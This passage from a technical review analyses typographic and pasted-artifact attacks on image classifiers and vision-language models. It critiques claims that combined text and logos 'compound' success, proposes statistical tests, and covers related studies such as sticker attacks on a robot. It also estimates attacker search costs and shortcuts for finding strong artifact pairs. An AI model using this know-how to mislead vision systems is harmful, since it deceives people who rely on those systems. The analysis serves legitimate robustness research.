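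Part of the difference may come from the choice of pictures. BusterX++ recognised 93.2% of GenImage's fakes with reasoning and 71.0% without it, so the test with reasoning included many harder fakes, whose classifications may also be easier to flip. A fairer comparison would use only pictures that the system classified correctly in both modes.

The researchers tested three versions of Qwen3.5, with about 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on 100 real and 100 fake pictures. Accuracy without overlays rose from 70% for the smallest model to 84% for the largest, but the text attacks generally became more effective too. For example, the instruction changed the smallest model's answer from real to fake on 74% of the real photos it had recognised, and the largest model's on 97.5%. The Getty logo showed no such trend, succeeding on 64% of the fakes that the smallest model had recognised, 29% for the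 middle one and 40% for the largest. The smallest model had recognised only 50 fakes, so its rate is imprecise.

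## What happens when artifacts are combined

Qraitem and colleagues found that pasting two artifacts of different types onto the same picture fooled the models more often than pasting either type alone. They write in their conference slides that combining artifacts "compounds the success rate". Some improvement is unsurprising, since a model that classifies a picture correctly with a word added may still misclassify it with a logo added. But the researchers also draw the stronger conclusion that text and graphics reinforce each other.

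### The experiment

The search had already produced a list of the most effective artifacts of each type for each target class. The pairs presumably came from these lists, but Qraitem and colleagues don't explain how they paired the artifacts or where they placed them. All three types worked best in the top middle, and two artifacts can't both fit there without overlapping, so at least one artifact in each pair was probably in a weaker position than when tested alone.

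The researchers chart the success rates of the single artifact types and their combinations, averaged over all models and datasets. In the text, they discuss these averages without giving numbers and use letters for the types inconsistently. They describe the strongest pairs, A+C and A+B, as text paired with a graphic, which would make A plain text. But they describe B+C as graphics without text combined with text, which would make C plain text. The second reading is more likely, because other charts in the study list graphics with text first, graphics without text second and plain text last.

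| Pair | If A is plain text | If C is plain text |
|---|---|---|
| A+C | Plain text and a graphic with text | Plain text and a graphic with text |
| A+B | Plain text and a graphic without text | Graphics with and without text |
| B+C | Graphics with and without text | Plain text and a graphic without text |

Either way, plain text with a lettered graphic was one of the two strongest pairs. For Japan, such a pair could be the word "katsu" beside the "Japan Cloud" logo. Both items contain lettering, so the pair's success is weak evidence that text and pictorial symbols reinforce each other. Every pair of different types includes some lettering, because only one of the three types has none.

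The study's 100% figure is the success rate of the best combination, not an average. Qraitem and colleagues report "near 100%" in their results section and 100% in their abstract, so they may have rounded up a rate of, for example, 99.6%. The averages in the chart must be lower than the best cases unless the pairs did equally well on every model and dataset.

### Three yardsticks

Let $p$ and $q$ be the success rates of two artifacts used alone, and $r$ the rate when both are in the picture. There are three natural values to compare $r$ with. Suppose a word succeeds on 70% of pictures and a graphic on 40%:

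| Yardstick | Formula | Value | Pictures that each artifact fools alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single member | $\max(p, q)$ | 70% | The graphic fools only pictures that the word also fools |
| Independence baseline | $1 - (1-p)(1-q)$ | 82% | The graphic works equally often whether or not the word does |
| Sum of the rates | $p + q$ | 110%, so at most 100% | The two fool different pictures as far as possible |

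Out of 100 pictures, the word works on 70 and fails on 30. Under the independence baseline, the graphic works on 40% of those 30, which adds 12 successes and brings the total to 82.

A pair that succeeds on 82% of pictures shows compounding, because it beats the word's 70%. It gives no sign of interaction, since each artifact could be having the same effect as it does alone. A pair that succeeds on 95% exceeds the baseline by 13 points, which suggests that the artifacts make each other more effective but doesn't prove it. The graphic might happen to work on 25 of the 30 pictures where the word fails and on only 15 of the other 70. Its own rate would still be 40%, and at least one of the two would work on 95 of the 100 pictures even without any interaction.

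A success rate for the pair that exceeds the sum of the individual rates is stronger evidence. If two artifacts succeed on 30% and 20% of pictures, at most 50% of the pictures are vulnerable to either one alone. If the pair succeeds on 65%, at least 15% of the pictures are vulnerable to the pair but to neither artifact alone. This holds as long as all three tests use the same pictures and positions. The test can't be used for artifacts with rates of 70% and 40%, because the pair's rate can't exceed their sum of 110%.

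Anyone with the results for each picture can count the pictures on which only the pair fools the classifier, instead of using yardsticks. They should also count the pictures on which one artifact works alone but the pair fails. This could happen if the second artifact raises the score of a third class. For example, an "ASIA center" logo meant to push the classifier toward Japan might raise the score for China.

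### Why independence is a demanding baseline

Two artifacts aimed at the same class probably tend to succeed on the same images. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) used CLIP to measure the cosine similarity between images and the words pasted onto them, then calculated the attack success rate for each of ten similarity groups. Attacks generally succeeded more often on images more similar to the word, whether the word was highly, moderately or minimally effective.

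A portrait that CLIP places near "senors" is probably also near "Retirement" and a pension logo. The artifacts will then tend to fool the same portraits, so a pair that doesn't interact will score below the independence baseline. In the example, such a pair might reach only 76%, so a result of 82% could involve some interaction.

Averaging over datasets creates the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose an experiment has two tasks:

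| Task | Word alone | Graphic alone | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 90% | 70% | 97% |
| Countries | 50% | 10% | 55% |
| Average | 70% | 40% | 76% |

Someone who saw only the average rates for the word and the graphic would calculate a baseline of 82%, although the correct average is 76%. In general,

$$\overline{\text{baseline}} = 1 - (1-\bar{p})(1-\bar{q}) - \operatorname{Cov}(p, q)$$

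where the bars denote averages over tasks, and the covariance $\operatorname{Cov}(p, q)$ is positive when both artifacts do well on the same tasks. If the pair averaged 80%, it would seem to fall short of independence while actually exceeding it by four points.

In the ICCV 2025 study, all three types of artifact worked better on portraits than on aircraft and countries, and all three worked best on OpenAI's CLIP. The covariance is therefore probably positive, and a baseline calculated from the averages in the chart would be too high. A fair test would calculate the baseline separately for each target, dataset and model, then average the results.

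### What the reported rates support

On average, pairs of artifacts mislead classifiers more often than single types do, which meets only the lowest standard for a combined effect. Qraitem and colleagues call this effect synergistic and infer that models don't treat text and graphics independently. But they compare the pairs only with single artifacts, which can't support that inference, because two artifacts that acted independently would also mislead more often together than the stronger one would alone.

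The rates near 100% are weaker evidence than they seem because they are reported without the rates of the individual artifacts in the same cases. Single artifacts in the study reached success rates of up to 90%. If a word with a 90% rate and a graphic with a 60% rate act independently, their expected combined rate is 96%. For two artifacts at 90%, it is 99%. A near-perfect result would be far more impressive for a word at 70% and a graphic at 40%, because their expected combined rate is only 82%.

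High success rates also make an interaction hard to detect. Suppose the pair with a baseline of 96% succeeds on 99 of 100 test pictures. Two independent artifacts would do at least that well about 9% of the time, so the result is compatible with no interaction. But if the baseline is 82%, 95 successes out of 100 are more than three standard errors above it.

Researchers who want to detect interaction should therefore use weak artifacts, although an attacker would want strong ones. They could weaken strong artifacts by shrinking or fading them. If two artifacts succeed 30% and 20% of the time on their own, the independence baseline is 44% and the sum is 50%, both far enough below 100% for a real interaction to be visible. Researchers could also record how far the target class's score is above or below the highest score among the other classes, because that gap can keep growing after nearly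 every prediction has changed.

### The cost of searching for pairs

An attacker who wants the best possible pair faces a far larger search than for a single artifact. The 87,000 artifacts form

$$\frac{87{,}000 \times 86{,}999}{2} \approx 3.8 \text{ billion}$$

pairs. The age task has thirty opposing-class images, so trying each pair once on every image would take about 114 billion model evaluations. On a machine that processes 1,000 pictures a second (an assumed speed), this would last 3.6 years, compared with about 44 minutes for all the single artifacts.

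Combining only the best artifacts takes far fewer evaluations. The ten best words and the ten best graphics form 100 pairs, which take 3,000 evaluations on the same thirty images. Even testing each pair in all 72 possible arrangements across nine positions would take only 216,000.

Choosing between strong pairs, however, takes more test pictures. If all 100 pairs in a two-class task had a true success rate of 90%, about 35 of them would tie for first with a perfect score on ten pictures.

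The shortcut misses pairs of artifacts that work well only together. Suppose the text fragments "pen" and "sion" each make a classifier label someone as old in only 2% of portraits. Neither would get near the top ten, even if they worked well side by side, where they spell "pension".

A search for single artifacts can also select artifacts that fool the classifier on the same images. Suppose adding a word fools the classifier on 70 of 100 portraits. A logo that succeeds on 40 adds nothing if those 40 are all among the 70. A logo that succeeds on only 20 would be a better partner if those 20 were all among the other 30, but the search would rank it lower.

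As a compromise between testing every pair and testing only the best artifacts, the attacker can paste the strongest word onto every picture and then search all the other artifacts for a partner. On the age task, this takes about 2.6 million evaluations, the same as the original search. If the word already works on 21 of the 30 portraits, the attacker can search for partners using only the other nine, which takes about 783,000 evaluations. The attacker then needs to check the best candidates on all 30 portraits, in case they stop the word from working on some of the 21. This search would find a weak logo that works well beside the chosen word, but it would still miss "pen" and "sion".

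Nobody knows whether many such hidden pairs exist, and random sampling would only partly answer the question. If 10,000 randomly chosen pairs included no strong one, an attacker could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.03% of all pairs are strong. With 3.8 billion pairs in total, that would still allow for more than a million strong ones.

### Missing controls

Qraitem and colleagues report combinations of different types of artifact but none of two artifacts of the same type, so their results don't show whether mixing types matters or whether any second artifact would do. In the *SLANT* experiments, more logos had already produced stronger effects, so variety isn't essential. If two words succeed as often as a word and a wordless graphic, the result would be weak evidence about how models connect text with symbols. Pasting the same word twice would be a useful extreme case.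 The second copy adds no new content, so any gain would have to come from repetition, its position or the larger area covered.

The pairs' advantage may also come from their larger area. If each artifact has the standard size, a tenth of the image, a pair covers a fifth, and single artifacts in the study became less effective as they shrank. The researchers don't report a comparison with equal total area. One could test a standard artifact, about 71 pixels across if "a tenth" refers to area, against two artifacts of about 50 pixels each, or test the usual pair against one artifact enlarged to 100 pixels. The first test would be harder for the pair, because shrinking a word may make it difficult to read.

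Testing an artifact with an irrelevant second artifact would help show whether the second one's content matters or only its presence. For example, the researchers could paste "senors" beside a retirement logo, then beside an unrelated logo with similar colours and lettering. If both pairs fooled the classifier equally often, the retirement logo's association with old age would have added nothing.

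The masking check needs an extra rule for pairs. The study's formula covers one artifact in one region, and Qraitem and colleagues don't explain how they applied it to two. Suppose that in a photo of a child, a word hides part of the face and a logo hides a school bag. A model might recognise the child with either region blank, but not with both. If the researchers blanked one region at a time, the photo would pass the check, and an error caused by covering the face and bag could be wrongly counted as the artifacts misleading the model.

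Blanking both regions together avoids this, but fewer photos will pass than in the single-artifact tests, and those that do are probably harder to attack. Comparing the pair's rate on these photos with the single rates on a larger set could therefore hide part of a real interaction. To make the rates comparable, the researchers would have to test the word, the graphic and the pair on only the photos that pass with both regions blank, keeping each artifact in the same position.

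## Why a combination can succeed where each artifact fails

A pair of artifacts can succeed more often than either one alone for at least three reasons. The two may fool the model on different pictures, so the pair works on more of them (coverage). Each may weaken the model's preference for the correct class, but only the two together weaken it enough to change the prediction (added evidence). Or one artifact may strengthen the other's effect (interaction). Qraitem and colleagues infer an interaction from their success rates, but coverage or added evidence could also produce high rates.

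### What each explanation predicts for a single picture

The explanations are easiest to tell apart in terms of the correct class's lead, which is its score minus the target class's score. The attack succeeds when this lead falls below zero and no third class outscores the target. Each score is a cosine similarity divided by $\tau$, which is about 0.01 in the released CLIP models, so a lead of 5 is a difference of 0.05 in cosine similarity.

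In this invented example, a word lowers the lead by 4 and a graphic lowers it by 3. The table shows the lead that remains on three pictures. The last column assumes the two artifacts together lower the lead by an extra 2.

| Lead with no artifact | Word alone | Graphic alone | Both: coverage | Both: added evidence | Both: interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 | −5.5 |
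| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −4 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | −1 |

Under coverage, the artifact with the stronger effect on a picture determines the model's response, so the pair never works on a picture where each artifact fails alone. The pair can outperform the better artifact only if each one works on some pictures where the other fails. For example, the word might work best on plain backgrounds and the graphic on busy ones.

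On the picture with a lead of 5, each artifact fails alone, but the pair succeeds whether the explanation is added evidence or interaction, so we can't use the predicted label to distinguish the two. The label is useful for this only on a picture like the last one, where the lead is larger than the two separate effects combined.

### A threshold is enough

Now suppose the leads of many pictures follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The word still reduces each lead by 4 and the graphic by 3, whether or not the other is present.

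With the word alone, the average lead is 1, and 15.9% of pictures fall below zero. With the graphic alone, the average is 2, and 2.3% fall below zero. Together they lower the average by 7, from 5 to −2, and the attack succeeds on 97.7% of pictures. The independence baseline for rates of 15.9% and 2.3% is only 17.8%.

The graphic alone fools the classifier only on pictures with leads below 3, and the word alone fools it on all of those too. Coverage therefore adds nothing in this example. The pair's gain comes from the 82% of pictures whose leads, between 4 and 7, are too large for either artifact alone.

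The comparison with independence depends heavily on how the leads are distributed. In the next table, the word always removes 4 and the graphic 3, with no interaction:

| Leads across pictures | Word | Graphic | Both | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 5, standard deviation 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 97.7% | 17.8% |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 10 | 40% | 30% | 70% | 58% |
| Exponential, mean 5 | 55.1% | 45.1% | 75.3% | 75.3% |
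| Half at 2, half at 20 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |

The same two artifacts can thus perform above, at or below the baseline. A pair may beat it just because the correct class led by similar margins in many of the pictures tested.

For normally distributed leads, the expected rate for the pair can be calculated without knowing the leads themselves. Let $\Phi$ be the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, and let $z = \Phi^{-1}(\text{rate})$ turn a rate back into such a point. If $p$ and $q$ are the two single rates, $r$ is the pair's rate and $0$ marks the rate with nothing pasted on, then

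$$z_r = z_p + z_q - z_0$$

In the first row of the table, this gives −1 − 2 + 5 = 2, which corresponds to 97.7%. If a word succeeds on 70% of pictures, a graphic succeeds on 40%, and the model picks the target for about 2% of pictures without any artifact, adding the evidence gives a predicted rate of nearly 99% for the pair. Two such moderate artifacts could therefore produce a near-perfect result without an interaction.

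### From success rates to "reinforce their reliance"

Qraitem and colleagues conclude that models don't treat text and graphics independently "but rather reinforce their reliance on both when they co-occur". Their argument seems to have five steps:

1. Pairs of different types mislead models more often than single artifacts do.
2. If models treated text and graphics independently, pairs would not have such a large advantage.
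3. Models therefore don't treat them independently.
4. Instead, each cue makes the model rely more on the other.
5. This worsens spurious correlations that the models learned during pretraining.

The success rates support step 1, at least on average. The argument fails at step 2 because "independently" could mean two things. It could mean that the two artifacts succeed on unrelated sets of pictures, which gives the independence baseline. It could also mean that each artifact has the same effect on the score whatever else is in the picture. A model in which the artifacts are independent in this second sense can still produce the jump from 15.9% and 2.3% for the separate artifacts to 97.7% for the combination.

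Such a jump can even be the right response to the evidence. Suppose a car's shape indicates its class correctly 99% of the time, the background and a nearby object each do so 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. With two equally common classes, Bayes' rule adds the cues' log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. These are 4.6 for the shape and 2.9 for each of the other cues. If only the background disagrees with the shape, the object cancels it out, and the total favors the shape's class by 4.6. If the background and the object both disagree with the shape, the total favors the other class by 1.3. A perfect reasoner would change its answer only when both cues indicated the other class, without trusting either cue more because of the other.

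Step 4 requires measuring the scores. Qraitem and colleagues chart the model's confidence in the target class for single artifacts, but not for pairs. Confidence would also be a poor measure because it is a probability, so equal changes in the lead don't change it by equal amounts. In a two-class task, a lead of 5 gives the target a confidence of 0.7%. An artifact that cuts the lead by 4 raises the confidence to 26.9%, and one that cuts it by 3 raises it to 11.9%. Together they cut the lead by 7, which raises the confidence to 88.1%. The joint gain is 87 points, compared with 26 and 11 for the single artifacts, even though their effects on the lead only add up.

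The paper also notes that graphics without text have moderate success alone and become much more effective when combined with text. This gain may come entirely from the text, which was the stronger of the two. If a graphic works on 40% of pictures and a word works on 70%, the pair can beat the graphic by 30 percentage points even if the graphic contributes nothing.

As for step 5, classifying a picture doesn't change the model's weights, so the correlations it has learned stay the same. The claim could instead mean that the model learned to associate text with graphics during training, perhaps because logos often appear beside brand names. Testing that would require data on which items appear together in the training images.

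### Two misleading cues in one photo

Researchers have studied pairs of cues under more controlled conditions than in the artifact experiments. In 2023, Zhiheng Li and co-workers, who had found the link between Chinese-character watermarks and cartons, built the UrbanCars dataset. A model must use a car's body to classify it as "urban" or "country". The researchers placed each car on an urban or rural background and added a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

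In the 8,000 training pictures, the background matches the car's class 95% of the time, and so does the object, independently of the background. Both cues point to the wrong class in only 0.25% of the pictures, or about 20. The test set has equal numbers of every combination, so it can measure accuracy when neither cue, one cue or both cues conflict with the car's class.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) rebuilt the dataset with its official generator and trained a ResNet-50 on it in the standard way. Accuracy was 98.5% on the mix of pictures seen in training. It fell by 8.3 points when only the background was in conflict, 10.1 points when only the object was, and 61.4 points when both were. The paper discloses that AI assistants helped to develop the theory, run the experiments and interpret the results, but the original study found a similar pattern, which makes the finding more credible.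 Alavi quotes the corresponding drops in that study as 15.3, 11.2 and 69.2 points.

Alavi also tested photos of birds with two cues, the background and a semi-transparent "© PHOTOSTOCK" watermark. This test is closer to an artifact attack because one cue is overlaid text. The next table shows all three sets of results as error rates, along with two predictions for the pictures with both cues in conflict. One prediction is the independence baseline, and the other uses the formula for added evidence, with $z_0$ calculated from the overall accuracy.

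| Experiment | Background in conflict | Other cue in conflict | Both in conflict | Independence predicts | Added evidence predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars, original | 17.7% | 13.6% | 71.6% | 28.9% | About 65% |
| UrbanCars, Alavi | 9.8% | 11.6% | 62.9% | 20.3% | About 58% |
| Birds with watermark, Alavi | 8.1% | 2.7% | 33.5% | 10.6% | About 26% |

Added evidence comes much closer in every case. The observed error rates are still five to eight points higher than it predicts, so the cues may also interact slightly. But the gap could also arise because the leads don't follow a bell curve, or because a cue affects some pictures more than others. The estimates are also sensitive to small changes in very low error rates. In Alavi's UrbanCars test, about one picture in 250 was wrong when both cues agreed with the car. If two in 250 had been wrong, the prediction would have been 47%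 instead of 58%.

Another of Alavi's experiments tested more directly whether effects add up. It used small pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial cues: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Because a computer drew the cues, Alavi could show the model the same animal with any combination of them. He measured how much reversing each cue changed the score for each picture, then added these effects to predict the accuracy when several cues were reversed. The predictions matched the measured accuracies very closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit. The accuracies ranged from near zero to near 100%, which makes a high $R^2$ easier to reach, but a strong interaction between the cues would have made the fit much worse.

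These experiments differ from artifact attacks in three ways. The models learned from datasets built to make the cues predictive, whereas CLIP learned from whatever was on the web. Nobody searched thousands of backgrounds for the most misleading one. And both cues were already in the UrbanCars pictures, where they helped the model when they matched the car. Moving a car from a city street to a field removes support for "urban" and adds support for "country", and both changes shift the model toward "country". Pasting a logo on a portrait removes no helpful cue unless the logo covers one.

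Alavi gives a small example of this double effect. If the car's shape contributes 1 to the lead and each of the two matching cues contributes 0.8, the lead is 2.6. Reversing either cue alone lowers the lead to 1, which leaves the answer unchanged, but reversing both lowers it to −0.6, which changes the answer.

### Measuring the cues inside the network

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, also used UrbanCars, but looked at scores as well as labels. They compared each picture $x$ with a version $x^{\setminus q}$ from which they had removed a cue $q$, and measured

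$$\Delta_q = z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})$$

where $z_c$ is the score of the class that the model predicted for the original picture. To remove the background cue, they swapped in a background of the opposite type. To remove the object, they restored the background behind it. They also designed a version with both changes. If the two cues simply add evidence, the drop in score for this joint version should equal the sum of the two separate drops.

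At successive layers of the network, they also replaced the activity at the cue's location with the activity from the version of the image without the cue. In early layers, this largely undid the cue's effect on the prediction. In 86% to 89% of the UrbanCars cases, the replacement stopped working in later layers, typically about two-thirds of the way through the network, because the cue's influence had spread to other locations. Two artifacts in opposite corners may therefore affect each other in the later layers even though they don't touch.

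Wang and Lu then trained a small module to remove a cue's influence at a suitable layer. With ResNet-50, the correction reduced the prediction's distance from the cue-free prediction to an average of 16% of its original value for backgrounds and 20% for objects. Wang and Lu suggest that the influence of small objects is harder to remove because they interact more with the car and the scene around them. The experiment didn't test this explanation separately, but if it is right, the same could be true of pasted logos.

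Wang and Lu's results also show how much the damage from misleading cues depends on the training procedure. With standard training, their ResNet-50 was right on 45.8% of pictures in the worst combination of class, background and object, compared with 20.0% for Alavi's. Wang and Lu kept the version of the model that did best on its worst group during validation, while Alavi kept the last one, which probably explains some of the gap.

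### Cues that cancel or compete

Because the effects add, cues can also cancel each other out. In the bird experiment, the standard model was right on 97.3% of pictures in which only the watermark pointed to the wrong class. Alavi then trained a model on pictures with randomly swapped backgrounds so that it would rely on them less. Its accuracy on the misleading-watermark pictures was lower, at 93.5%, because it made less use of the background, which pointed to the right class and had helped the standard model offset the watermark. Similarly, making a model ignore the watermark lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%.

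Genuine cues in an image work against an artifact attack in the same way. A logo that pushes the classifier toward "Japan" may work on a photo of a plain street in Brazil but fail if the photo also shows a Brazilian flag. Two artifacts aimed at different targets would also tend to weaken each other.

Artifacts for the same target could also weaken each other. An attention head's weights across all patches add up to 1, so a second word may reduce the weight on the first. Two words for "senior" might then lower the lead by less than the sum of their separate effects. Qraitem and colleagues give only average rates for combinations, which would hide any pair that did worse than its stronger artifact alone.

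Tests that check only the predicted label can also miss a cue when other cues compete with it. When Alavi gave a model eight redundant cues, changing one at a time rarely changed the prediction, because the others outweighed it. Counting label changes detected none of the cues in three of five runs, while measuring changes in the score detected all eight.

### A test that could decide

Telling the three explanations apart requires four versions of each photo, with the artifacts in fixed positions. A blank patch fills any position without an artifact, so all four versions hide the same parts of the photo.

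| Version | Lead |
|---|---|
| Two blank patches | $m_0$ |
| Word and a blank patch | $m_T$ |
| Graphic and a blank patch | $m_G$ |
| Word and graphic | $m_{TG}$ |

The word's effect is $m_0 - m_T$, the graphic's is $m_0 - m_G$ and their joint effect is $m_0 - m_{TG}$. The part of the joint effect that the single effects don't explain is

$$I = (m_0 - m_{TG}) - (m_0 - m_T) - (m_0 - m_G) = m_T + m_G - m_0 - m_{TG}$$

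For the picture with a lead of 5 in the first table, the value for added evidence is 1 + 2 − 5 + 2 = 0. For the interaction in the last column, it is 2, the extra amount that the artifacts remove together. For coverage, it is −3, because the weaker artifact's whole effect is lost. A negative value closer to zero would indicate partial competition.

A researcher could then take the pictures on which only the pair succeeds and count how many have a lead $m_0$ smaller than the sum of the two artifacts' separate effects. That sum is enough to explain the successes on those pictures, while the remaining successes require an interaction between the artifacts.

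The lead has to compare the target with the same rival, normally the correct class, in all four versions. If the rival is whichever other class scores highest, it may change from Brazil to China when the logo appears, and $I$ may differ from zero even though every class's score changes additively. Wang and Lu's measure would not be enough here because it follows only the score of the predicted class, so it can't show whether the target has caught up.

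With CLIP, $I$ is worth calculating both from cosine similarities and from the picture's embedding before CLIP scales it to a standard length. Scaling can't change which class wins, but it can make additive effects look slightly non-additive. Before scaling, the lead is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, so $I$ must be zero if the word and the graphic each shift the embedding by the same amount whether or not the other is present. Any real interaction must therefore arise inside the image encoder, and Wang and Lu's method of replacing activity layer by layer could help locate it.

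Testing each pair on a hundred pictures takes only 400 model evaluations. If $I$ varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 1, its average has a standard error of 0.1, small enough to detect an interaction of 0.3, a tenth of the 3 that the graphic removes in the example. The test should use pictures that the search didn't use.

The answer would also affect how an attacker should search. With the same bell curve, which has a mean lead of 5, a graphic that removes only 2 would succeed alone on about 0.1% of pictures. A test on thirty pictures would almost certainly show no successes, the same result as for a graphic with no effect. Yet adding this graphic to the word would raise the success rate from 15.9% to 84.1%. If effects mostly add up, an attacker who can see the scores could find such graphics by ranking single artifacts by how much they lower the lead, without testing billions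 of pairs.

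## Comparison with other attacks that paste or draw visible content

An artifact attack is one of several ways to fool a classifier with visible content. Other attackers write the name of a wrong class on the image, draw a few strokes over it, or paste in part of another photo. These attacks differ in how the attacker chooses the added content and how much access to the model that choice requires. Researchers also measure them differently, which probably explains much of the gap between their published results.

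### Written words

The basic typographic attack needs no search and no access to the model, but later versions choose the words more carefully.

In 2024, Qraitem and four co-workers introduced self-generated attacks, in which a VLM generates the misleading text. According to *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, the VLM names a class that looks similar to the true one and, in one version, adds a description to make the deception more convincing. For a photo of a wolf, it might generate "husky" and add "a sled dog resting in the snow" (an invented example). A similar class is a sensible choice because the attacked model probably scores it only slightly below the correct one. The description may help against models such as LLaVA, which could use it as support for the wrong answer.

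The multi-image study measured similarity directly instead of prompting a model. It concerns an attacker who submits many pictures to a screening system. Repeating a word across pictures would look suspicious, so the attacker may use each word only once and must decide which word goes on which picture. The researchers used 579 one-word class names from ImageNet and attacked an OpenCLIP model on pictures it had classified correctly.

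Assigning words by their cosine similarity to the pictures raised the success rate by 21% over random assignment. It is unclear from the abstract whether this is a relative increase or percentage points, so a starting rate of 50% could have risen to 60.5% or 71%. The study's main measure counts any wrong answer as a success. An attacker who wants only the answer "senior" can't switch to a more similar word without changing the target, but could use the same similarity measurement to pick the most vulnerable portraits.

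The largest test of handwritten words is SCAM, the collection of sticky-note photos. Westerhoff and colleagues photographed 660 kinds of object with 206 different words, using nine phones. Across 99 models that compare embeddings, the words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The researchers also tested a dozen models that write answers, and made a second version of each photo with the word typed in a standard font. The table shows the accuracy of some of these models:

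| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L-14-336 | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B-32, LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B-16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
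| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

All three LLaVA models use the CLIP encoder in the first row, so the largest must get much of its robustness from its language model. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that larger language models reduce the weakness, but the improvement isn't steady. LLaVA's 13-billion version did no better than its 7-billion version, and the 12-billion version of Google's Gemma 3 did worse on handwritten words than the 4-billion version. In Lee and colleagues' tests, by contrast, pasted text generally worked better on larger models, perhaps because a picture often gives little evidence of whether AI generated it. A clock is easy to recognise, so a capable language model should be able to ignore a note that reads "taxi".

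Westerhoff and colleagues also conclude that typed words are a good stand-in for handwriting. Among the embedding models that were reliable on blank notes, typed words also worked on 95% of the photos on which handwriting worked. But typed words fooled these models on 43% of photos, compared with 31% for handwriting, so tests with digitally pasted text may overstate how well handwritten attacks work.

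Training data made a large difference. With the same ViT-B-16 encoder, a model trained on CommonPool, an unfiltered pool of web images, correctly classified 88.7% of the handwritten attacks, while one trained on a subset selected with CLIP correctly classified 71.2%. This fits the earlier evidence that filtering with CLIP favours captions that repeat visible words, but the model trained on unfiltered data may also have learned less overall, including how to read.

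SCAM and the multi-image study both tested the OpenCLIP model in the second row of the table. In SCAM, typed words lowered its accuracy by 42 points. In the multi-image study, a class name counted as highly effective if the model returned that class for more than 20% of pictures. The model had two options in SCAM and 1,000 in the multi-image study, and the pictures and word placement also differed, so the two results don't show which kind of word is stronger.

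*Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) tested typographic attacks on a robot in a simulated home. The robot's original object detector didn't respond to text, so Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP. They then placed stickers with the name of the object the robot had to fetch, so that CLIP would mistake something else for it. The robot stored the wrong label in its map of the home, and the label stayed there after the sticker was out of view. In some runs, the robot then picked up the wrong object and delivered it.

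They report that the attack succeeded in 40 of 59 runs (67.8%). The 59 came from a set of 1,199, most of which the robot couldn't complete even without an attack. The rate applies only to runs in which the researchers could clearly blame the sticker for a failure, and with so few runs, its margin of error is about 12 percentage points.

### Searched text against the class name

Qraitem and colleagues claim in their conference slides that their text artifacts are "more effective than prior work typographic attacks". Neither the March 2025 version of their paper nor the conference supplement gives a success rate for class names, so neither shows how large the advantage is.

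A large search could produce such an advantage even if the class name is more misleading than nearly any other text. Suppose the class name lowers the correct class's lead by 4. Other strings lower it by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and their effects follow a bell curve. The class name is then stronger than 99.87% of strings. But among 10,000 strings, 13 or 14 would still beat it, and the best would typically lower the lead by about 4.85. If the leads across pictures have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier example, the success rates are:

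| Pasted text | Reduction in the lead | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Typical string | 1 | 0.003% |
| Class name | 4 | 15.9% |
| Best of 10,000 strings | About 4.85 | About 44% |

These numbers are invented, and real effects may not follow a bell curve, but the example shows that choosing the best of thousands of strings can alone explain a large gain.

Placement could add to the advantage. Qraitem and colleagues chose the best position for each text artifact, and the slides don't show whether they did the same for the class name. Some class names may also be weak attacks. In the multi-image study, the model returned the pasted name less than 5% of the time for some names and more than 20% of the time for others. A search can improve more on a weak name, so a few weak names could account for most of an average gain.

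The simplest check would be to put the class name back among the 87,000 candidates and report its rank, since Qraitem and colleagues removed exact names before the search. If the name ranked near the top for most targets, the search would mainly be finding slightly better versions of the older typographic attack. If hundreds of unrelated strings ranked above it, models would have a much wider weakness to text than that attack suggests.

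The other check, suggested earlier, is a separate search over versions of the class name, with as many to choose from as there were text artifacts. For someone who can't query any model, the plain class name is still the obvious first choice because it requires no search.

### Pasted photos

Copy/paste attacks use part of an ordinary photo instead of text or a logo. Casper and colleagues used SNAFUE to find such photos for attacking ResNet-18, a classifier trained without captions. SNAFUE screens natural images by their similarity to synthetic adversarial patches.

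They first tried to reproduce all nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of from earlier work, and found working natural images for each. The method then found many new ones:

| Pasted content | True class | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | Envelope | Carton |
| Cats | Photocopier | Printer |
| Young children | Bicycle built for two | Tricycle |

Casper and colleagues attribute the envelope and bicycle errors to bias in the training data. This is plausible, since cats like to sit in boxes and young children ride tricycles. In other cases, the classifier seems to confuse two things because they share visual features. It associated black-and-white birds with killer whales, parallel lines with spatulas, and red or orange cars with fiddler crabs. The graphics without text in the ICCV 2025 study may also work for either reason.

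The main experiment covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, the researchers chose the five classes that ResNet-18 most often confused with it, and selected ten natural images for each of the 5,000 pairs. They defined an image's success rate as the share of pictures assigned to the target class with the image pasted on, minus the share without it. Of the 50,000 pasted images, 3,451 (6.9%) had a success rate of at least 50%.

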